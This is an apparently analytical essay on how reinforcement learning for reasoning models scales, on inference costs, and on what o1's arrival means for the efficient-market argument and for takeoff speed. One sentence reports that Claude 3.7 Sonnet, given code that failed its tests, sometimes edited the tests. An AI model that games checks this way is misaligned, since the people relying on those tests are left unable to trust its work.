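R(C) is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 hours and B is 1. It scores about 24% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first two tenfold increases add about 16 points each, and the third adds about 3. A researcher who saw only the middle of the curve would take it for a straight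 line, as in OpenAI's charts. Ord, too, assumed that those lines were the middle of an S-curve.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000 hours. They also found that recipes have different ceilings. More precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones, so before o1, a company that judged reinforcement learning by small trials could have dropped the recipe that would have done best at scale.

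The ceiling in the formula is specific to one model and one set of training problems, and a better base model raises it. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, then kept improving towards a much higher ceiling. Longer answers also raised the ceiling, though they slowed early progress. A company that has exhausted the gains on one base model can therefore expect more from the next. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies the compute for both pretraining and post-training to look for a law describing how the gains depend on the base model.

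Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that Khatri and colleagues' curve predicts far less than the scaling laws for pretraining. The curve uses the beginning of a run to predict the rest, on problems like those in training, whereas a pretraining law predicts how a bigger model will perform before anyone trains it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) narrows the claim further. It found theoretical grounds for both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but how well the fitted curves predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

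Cheng and colleagues also tested how training on mathematics affects other subjects, using the same 48,000 mathematics problems to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one model got better while the other got worse. Reinforcement learning in one subject therefore doesn't guarantee gains in others, and companies that want broad improvement have to train on many kinds of task. Training also changed how Qwen solved problems. On a set of 240 questions, it used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question across its attempts, down from 3.24 before training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at that question.

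### Why Ord and Epoch AI differ

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord and accepts much of his account. It agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, more inference often seems to be the cheaper way to improve, and reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful. It disagrees with him about how far to trust the slopes and which costs to count.

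Ord's 10,000-fold estimate comes from a few points on charts without numbers. Epoch AI argues that such slopes also change as methods improve. ScaleRL, the best recipe from Khatri and colleagues, had a slope more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If OpenAI's methods had improved as much, the same gain would need half as many tenfold steps, and Ord's estimate would fall to 100-fold, about the same as for inference. Epoch AI concedes that those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. But it suspects that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the budget, and that OpenAI has since found better methods.

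Epoch AI also tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, whereas Ord tracked the rising cost per answer of the best models at each moment. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls 5 to 10 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling very fast. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later.

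Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the hardest task that becomes possible each year would cost ten times as much as the previous year's if prices stayed the same. If prices instead fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the cost of the hardest tasks stays level or at most doubles, while everything models could already do gets much cheaper. Epoch AI is right that no particular ability stays expensive, and Ord is right that the newest abilities are expensive to use when they appear. It is unclear how much Epoch AI's trend overstates the savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and, as Epoch AI admits, tend to be more brittle.

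A further objection is that the cost per task can rise simply because the tasks are larger, and larger tasks take more work for people as well as for models. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this distinction. Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $5 that would cost $100 to have a person do, and its successor does an eight-hour job for $40, against $800 for the person. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but the model still costs 5% as much as the person, so the trend need not make AI uneconomic. If the eight-hour job had cost $400, the model would have gone from 5% to 50% of the human cost, and the developer could make only a few more gains that way. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but this is a conjecture, as the post's charts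 use invented data to illustrate the idea. A reader's comment below the post proposes testing it by comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons have doubled on METR's tasks.

### One-time gain or lasting direction?

Two views of the episode had formed by 2025. The first is that developers made a one-time gain by adding a cheap stage to training. The best arguments for it are Ord's arithmetic on the cost of each further step and the shortage of good training problems. Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that companies might struggle to find or write enough difficult and varied problems with checkable answers. It expected growth in reasoning compute to slow to about fourfold a year in 2026, which might also slow progress. A preprint version of Ord's essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, forecast that most future gains from this kind of training would need orders of magnitude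 more reasoning tokens, which would raise the cost of running the models correspondingly.

On the second view, the first mathematics results were only the start. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) expected companies to apply the method across hundreds of specialised domains. They wrote that where a task has no single right answer, another model could grade attempts against a list of criteria, as OpenAI had already done to train models when to refuse requests. They thought reinforcement learning might be the last new method needed before artificial general intelligence, but that the simulated workplaces in which models would practise would be hard to build. An outside tester found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given code that failed its tests, sometimes edited the tests. Amodei made a bolder forecast, that AI smarter than almost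 all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Progress through 2026 fits the second view better. The index on which o1-mini had first stood out kept rising at the faster rate, and the two companies that published training curves that year both reported steady gains. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success rates rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, for a single attempt and for the best of 16, and rising smoothly on tasks outside the training set. Microsoft AI reported similar gains over many thousands of steps. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools and one for helpfulness and safety, and then merged them into one. Patel and AJ had expected companies to work domain by domain, much like this.

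Microsoft's model is also the clearest modern evidence that the method doesn't depend on copying earlier reasoning models. Microsoft AI kept text written by language models out of the pretraining data as far as it could and gave the base model no examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The trained model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. But the base model dated from 2026 and had 962 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show what a 2022 model could have done.

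Neither company's result refutes Ord's argument, however. Both were late entrants, and neither published its reinforcement learning compute as a share of pretraining in those accounts. They may have been making the same early gains, for little compute, that OpenAI had made two years earlier. Ord's forecast about inference has also held up quite well. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity overall grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a shortage soon, mainly for agents that work through very long texts, which would push up the price of the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Developers are also training models to be brief. Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long, and partway through training it began to solve AIME problems with far fewer tokens, before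 lengthening its answers again to score higher.

By the end of 2026, progress had not flattened, contrary to the strong version of the one-time view, which predicted that it would once the cheap steps ran out. A weaker version has a good deal of support. The millionfold increase in reinforcement learning for at most double the training cost was available once, and the first few companies used most of it within a year of o1-preview. Since then, each further increase has required chips that could otherwise be used for pretraining or for serving customers. Whether more reinforcement learning is still worth the compute depends on how much it improves performance after it has overtaken pretraining, and no developer has published that curve.

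## What does the case imply for the efficient-market argument?

The five checks set out at the beginning now have answers, some firmer than others.

1. Was the gain possible earlier? In part. Reasoning training would probably have worked on GPT-4's base model in 2022 or 2023, but weaker models of the time would have improved mainly on easy problems. Nobody has run the clean test.
2. Was it visible? The parts and most of the combination were in print by early 2024, but the size of the payoff wasn't.
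3. Was it neglected? Not by OpenAI, which worked on the problem from 2021. Its rivals seem to have put little into it before September 2024, unless they kept their work private.
4. Was it large for its cost? Yes. On suitable tests it was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, and the training behind roughly half of that took a small fraction of one run.
5. Did it arrive in a step? There was a small step, worth six months to a year of progress on the fairest trend, and progress was about twice as fast afterwards.

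OpenAI's early start and the modest jump fit the efficient-market argument, but the public papers and the high return don't. Readers could conclude that the argument holds, fails, or holds only in a narrower form, depending on which findings they give the most weight.

### If the argument survives

Much of what the efficient-market argument predicts did happen. Weaker versions came first, in 2021 and 2022, when chain-of-thought prompting, verifiers and STaR each delivered a small part of the gain. Six rivals announced reasoning models within six months of o1-preview, and the jump fell well short of AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity on every baseline.

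In another part of the 2021 debate among Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky and others, the researcher Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect smooth progress. He argued that past ideas and technologies have not been so lumpy that the law of large numbers fails, at least when thousands or millions of people contribute. Many improvements of different sizes, arriving at different times, add up to fairly steady progress. He thought a secret algorithm that brought a huge jump, with no worse predecessors, would be a "separate, additional miracle" on top of everything else people expect from advanced AI. Reasoning training had several worse predecessors, so it was not a jump of this kind.

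Cotra explained that Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not on measures that almost nobody works on, such as the height a machine can fly. On this view, the Wright brothers' first flight wasn't a discontinuity, because it had no immediate effect on the travel industry. Competition mathematics may be more like height flown, and METR's software tasks more like cost per mile. Time horizons on METR's tasks did not jump at o1-preview.

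Yudkowsky's answer was that the Wright brothers built a machine and it flew. In hindsight, the flight fits a larger story about industry and travel, but people at the time would have had little success using that story to predict it. The same is true of o1. Davidson and colleagues didn't single out reasoning training in their survey of December 2023, though it is easy now to list STaR and GRPO as o1's predecessors. Before o1-preview, no leading developer sold a crude reasoning model, so customers never saw the intermediate versions that Christiano's argument predicts.

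A defender can answer that the intermediate versions existed inside OpenAI. That supports the claim that technology improves in small increments more than it supports the claim about markets. Economists distinguish markets whose prices reflect all public information from markets whose prices also reflect what insiders know. If one company knew for 9 to 20 months that reasoning training worked, and its rivals didn't act on the public papers, then the market for AI techniques was inefficient in both senses.

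In 2021 Christiano expected surprises from secret projects to become rarer. Three years later, a secret project surprised the public with the most important new technique in the field. One case can't show a trend, but secrecy hasn't obviously declined since. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic still relied heavily on records that outsiders can't see.

### If the argument fails

On the opposite reading, the case is about as clear a failure of the efficient-market argument as there could be. By 2023 the ideas were public, GPT-4 existed, and the training problems were free to download. Companies were paying tens of millions of dollars for each large pretraining run and planning bigger ones. Yet a stage of training that later cost DeepSeek about $1 million could have improved their models as much, on some tests, as a tenfold larger run. It also worked on the tasks that developers advertised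 most.

Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks fit this picture well. He guessed that GPT-3 already contained enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, but that nobody had yet worked out how to train the ability into its output. Once people understood the problem, he wrote, it would look clear in retrospect that they could have had the ability in 2020 by using compute the right way. He was describing slack in a well-funded field three years before o1, though in translation rather than mathematics. He also allowed that people might gain the ability through many small discoveries.

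Cotra also proposed a bet that o1 would have tested, on how many of a basket of performance measures would, within two or three years, break above the trend linking model size to performance. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but doubted that he and Christiano could agree on what counted as a break. He expected each of them to claim the ordinary trend as his own prediction. Reasoning models did better than their conventional counterparts on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, with little more training compute, so such a basket would probably have risen above the trend. But o1 came near the end of the window, and Christiano could have disputed the result because o1 used extra inference.

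The slack may also have lasted beyond OpenAI's release of o1. In August 2025, after every large developer had worked on reasoning models for almost a year, Epoch AI still thought it likely that many easy improvements remained. If competition used up visible gains quickly, fewer should have been left by then.

The main weakness of this reading is that a training run can take little compute and still be a poor bet. The training half of the gain replaced between 11 and 43 times the compute it took. Suppose a laboratory could have tested many ideas with the same amount of compute each, and the failed ideas returned nothing. It would break even if one idea in 43 worked at the higher return, or one in 11 at the lower. Reasoning training was a good bet only if its chance of success looked better than that beforehand. Some of OpenAI's leaders evidently thought it did. Meta's managers had less reason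 to think so after their company's disappointing trial.

The opportunity may also have been brief. If reasoning training needed a base model as good as GPT-4, Google and Anthropic missed it for less than a year, which is an ordinary delay in most industries.

### Was reasoning training a crowded field?

Both readings depend on Kosoy's boundary problem, because the argument promises smoothness only in crowded fields.

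| Where to draw the boundary | Who was working there before September 2024 | What the argument predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in general | Every large developer, with billions of dollars a year | No large jump | A small jump, then faster progress |
| AI for competition mathematics | At least four serious groups | Modest jumps | A gain of 65 points on the AIME |
| Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought in ordinary language | OpenAI and perhaps a few others | Nothing, since jumps are normal in small fields | A large jump |

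Someone who draws the narrowest boundary can't be proved wrong, because the argument then makes no prediction. Cotra's rule about measures is the best protection against choosing the boundary after seeing the results, and it favours the first row, because customers pay for general usefulness and developers compete to provide it.

Mathematics is a doubtful case. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano described theorem proving as an area with historically low investment and relatively low impact, so he said in advance that a surprise there wouldn't bear much on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas. That was fair for programs built only to prove theorems, but the surprise came from a general method. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI reasoning model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), taking two 4.5-hour exams without tools or the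 internet. According to the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it used only general-purpose techniques. The same family of techniques had by then also improved answers in programming and science.

The technique is therefore not confined to mathematics. People can develop a method in an area where few others work and then apply it in the most crowded part of the field. On competition mathematics and programming, an uncrowded technology did rapidly overtake the state of the art, which Christiano had said would surprise him, but on the broader measures the lead was months rather than years.

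### If the argument needs narrowing

A narrower version of the argument keeps part of each reading. In this version, competition smooths total progress but not the arrival of individual techniques, and companies invest fully in an opportunity only once someone has shown that it works.

Suppose that developing a technique costs $100 million, failures and salaries included, and that success is worth $1 billion. If a company thinks the technique has a 5% chance of working, the project is worth $50 million on average, less than it costs, so the company sensibly declines. Then a rival demonstrates the technique. The chance of success rises to perhaps 90%, the project is worth $900 million, and everyone starts at once. The technique is the same, but people now know it works. This matches how quickly rivals followed o1-preview.

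It also explains how a technique can arrive suddenly while total progress stays fairly smooth. A tenfold improvement equals about 13 of the common 1.2-fold improvements that Amodei described, multiplied together. If dozens of small improvements arrive each year alongside larger training runs, one big technique changes the rate of progress without causing a sharp jump. But a tenfold gain also equalled about 18 months' growth in OpenAI's training compute, so it was too large to average out completely.

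The best objection to this version is that it loses most of what made the argument useful. Christiano's two curves were supposed to provide warning, but the narrower version gives no warning before a technique is demonstrated and predicts only that others will quickly imitate it afterward. This combines something close to Yudkowsky's view of individual techniques with Christiano's view of the total.

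A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a demonstration. STaR and DeepSeekMath had already shown modest gains publicly. A $1 million trial on a strong base model might have turned the 5% into a much firmer number, and large companies could easily afford one. Either they judged small trials misleading, as Meta's were, or nobody with a strong model was looking. So the narrower version has to be that only a demonstration at scale moves the market.

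The narrower version still makes predictions that could fail. If a company kept a publicly demonstrated technique to itself for two years while capable rivals tried to copy it, competition wouldn't be working as this version predicts. The reasoning case fits so far, with a public lead of a few months. This version has the best support of the three, partly because it is a weaker claim.

### What others have concluded about takeoff

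The 2021 debate was part of a larger one about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Since o1 came out, several writers have cited reasoning models in arguments about how fast takeoff would be.

The forum post *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* makes the most direct claim. It suggests giving GPT-4 100 times the inference compute to find out what GPT-5 will be able to do with 100 times the training compute. If performance rises with the logarithm of training compute plus the logarithm of inference compute, a 100-fold increase in either has the same effect. A developer could then test a dangerous ability at high cost in a model it had already checked for safety, before training the model that would have the ability cheaply, which would make big surprises at release rarer.

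Commenters found gaps in this argument. One pointed out that no amount of inference compute would make GPT-2 solve AIME problems. The history of o1 supports that objection. The original GPT-4 gained little from thinking for longer, so using extra inference to preview future models in 2023 would have missed the gains that reasoning training was about to bring. Extra inference can show roughly what a larger model of the same kind could do, but not what a new training method would add. Another commenter argued more generally that if somebody found a model design that was 100 times more efficient, capability would jump at once, and that existing scaling laws set only a lower limit on progress. A third thought that current methods plus a great deal of inference might be enough to discover such a design.

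"Slow" is also confusing. In this debate a slow takeoff is a smooth one, and it can begin earlier than a fast takeoff would, because useful but imperfect AI arrives sooner. One commenter on the post complained about this and preferred "smooth" and "sharp". Reasoning models fit the description of a smooth takeoff, and they also bring powerful AI closer.

Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* gives another gradualist reading. It treats reasoning models as continuous with earlier innovations, each of which extended the range of tasks AI could do without transforming the business of developing it. In its view, AI would need more breakthroughs, for example in long-term memory and robotics, before it could automate all valuable work. Despite this overall continuity, the essay expects a huge leap in mathematics, and compares the situation to the years just before AlphaGo, when DeepMind's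 rapid progress surprised most forecasters. It puts the chance that AI will be better than top mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027 at about three in five.

Christiano's position is the most useful, because he wrote it down before the event. In the 2021 exchanges he expected simple ways of using test-time compute to bring continuous improvements in reasoning, including theorem proving, but not human-level results within five years. He and Yudkowsky then bet on whether an AI could win IMO gold by 2025, with Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. Christiano said that losing would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on gradual scaling. After the 2025 olympiad he confirmed that he had lost.

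### How far one case should move a reader

Christiano promised that if he lost, he would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which means doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. He later agreed with a commenter that this was too much as a general rule. Each man had thought about the question for only a few hours, and the commenter would have changed the weights by about 5%. Doubling is far from 5%, so a worked example for reasoning models is useful.

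A reader who starts out 70% confident in the efficient-market argument has odds of 7 to 3 in its favor. Suppose, using likelihoods invented to show the arithmetic, that one new technique in 20 leaves a large gain unused for a year or more if the argument is right, and three in 20 do if it is wrong. Such a gain is then three times as likely if the argument is wrong, so finding one in a technique picked at random would lower the odds to 7 to 9, or 44% confidence.

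But people discuss reasoning training because it was the most conspicuous technique of its period, so it isn't a random sample. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one left a large gain unused is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, if the argument is right, and 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%, if it is wrong. The evidence is therefore only twice as likely if the argument is wrong. The odds that the argument is right become 7 to 6, or 54%, a change of one bit, as Christiano had offered.

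The rest of the case favours the argument a little. Suppose the small jump and the quick arrival of rivals had a 60% chance if the argument is right and 45% if it is wrong. The two figures are close because a cheap technique is easy to copy either way. This evidence multiplies the odds by four-thirds and brings the reader's probability back up to 61%. The table repeats the calculation for two readers who both start at 70% but understand the argument differently.

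| How often techniques leave a large gain unused, if the argument is right or wrong | Confidence if the case were random | If it was the most conspicuous of ten | After the small jump and quick rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 15% | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| 5% or 15% | 44% | 54% | 61% |
| 2% or 20% | 19% | 32% | 39% |

The reader in the last row, who held a strict version of the argument in which exceptions hardly ever happen, should lose a lot of confidence in it. The reader in the first row always expected exceptions, so their view should barely change. Christiano was closer to the first-row reader, since he had always allowed for some large surprises.

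All three readers should also discount the result, because it isn't certain that large slack existed. If there is a one in two chance that older base models could have delivered most of the gain, the middle reader should end up around 65%. A fall of five to ten points is a reasonable response to one case. Anyone who goes from 70% to 20% must have believed a stricter claim than the one Christiano wrote.

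### The cases that nobody counts

The figure of ten candidates was a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. There is no good count, because people write the history of slack that pays off, while ideas that looked just as promising and led nowhere get a few papers and are then forgotten. For example, Epoch AI notes that efforts to improve language models' reasoning with tree search had brought only modest success, and DeepSeek reported failures too. If companies had put large sums into tree search in 2022 because the papers looked good, nobody would now credit them with finding an overlooked opportunity.

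Other slack is missing from the record because nobody has used it yet. This biases the record in favour of the efficient-market argument by making the market look more efficient than it is. The two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

Correcting the bias towards successes requires a list fixed in advance. A researcher would list every training or inference technique with published evidence of promise by a certain date, whether or not it later worked, and follow them all for several years. They would record when each technique first became possible on a leading model, when a developer first used it at scale, and how much it improved performance. Davidson and colleagues' survey could be a start, because it predates o1. But it covers techniques that had already worked at a small scale, so the list would also need ones that hadn't.

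Even a modest list of techniques would be much stronger evidence than one famous case. Under the middle reader's likelihoods, about two techniques out of 40 should leave a large gain unused if the argument is right, and about six if it is wrong. Finding two would raise that reader's confidence in the argument from 70% to about 95%, while finding six would lower it to about 12%.

The invisible slack has to be measured differently. Each year, a developer could apply the best current methods to its base models from one, two and three years earlier, and compare the results with what the models achieved when they were new. The difference would be the slack those models had, whichever technique uncovered it. This would miss gains not yet discovered, but repeating it would show whether the total was growing or shrinking. Only companies that keep their old base models can do this for the leading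 systems.

### The same opening with ten times the money

Christiano expects fields to become more efficient as they grow, so the reasoning case would be weaker evidence about his argument if spending in 2023 was still too low for the argument to apply.

Ten times the money would have shortened the search for a method by less than a factor of ten. If each independent team has the same chance of success per month, ten times as many teams find the method in a tenth of the time on average. But ten times the money would not have produced ten times as many independent teams. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and shared the same doubts about reinforcement learning, and much of any extra money would have gone to larger pretraining runs. If the number of independent teams had only tripled, the search would have taken a third as long on average.

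Scaling a method and preparing a release also take time, and extra teams do little to shorten these stages. If the search took 5 to 16 of the 25 months between GPT-4's training and o1-preview, cutting only the search to a tenth would have reduced the whole period to between 11 and 21 months. Rivals would probably have gained more, since ten times the money would have given them a base model of GPT-4's quality sooner.

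More money could also have made the first release more impressive. A laboratory with ten times the compute could have scaled up reinforcement learning by another factor of ten before its first release, which by Ord's rule adds about 15 points on a test like the AIME. The wait would have been shorter and the jump larger, so richer competitors would make public progress smoother only if a rival released a weaker version first.

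Christiano makes an exception for fields where spending rises too fast for anyone to use up the easy gains, and that exception matters here. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at about 90 times its 2023 rate. Reasoning training seems to have become worthwhile only once base models were good enough, so growth in one part of the field created an opening in another. Larger budgets bring in more people to look for such openings, but rapid growth keeps creating new ones. The yearly test on old base models would show whether people are finding openings faster than growth creates them.
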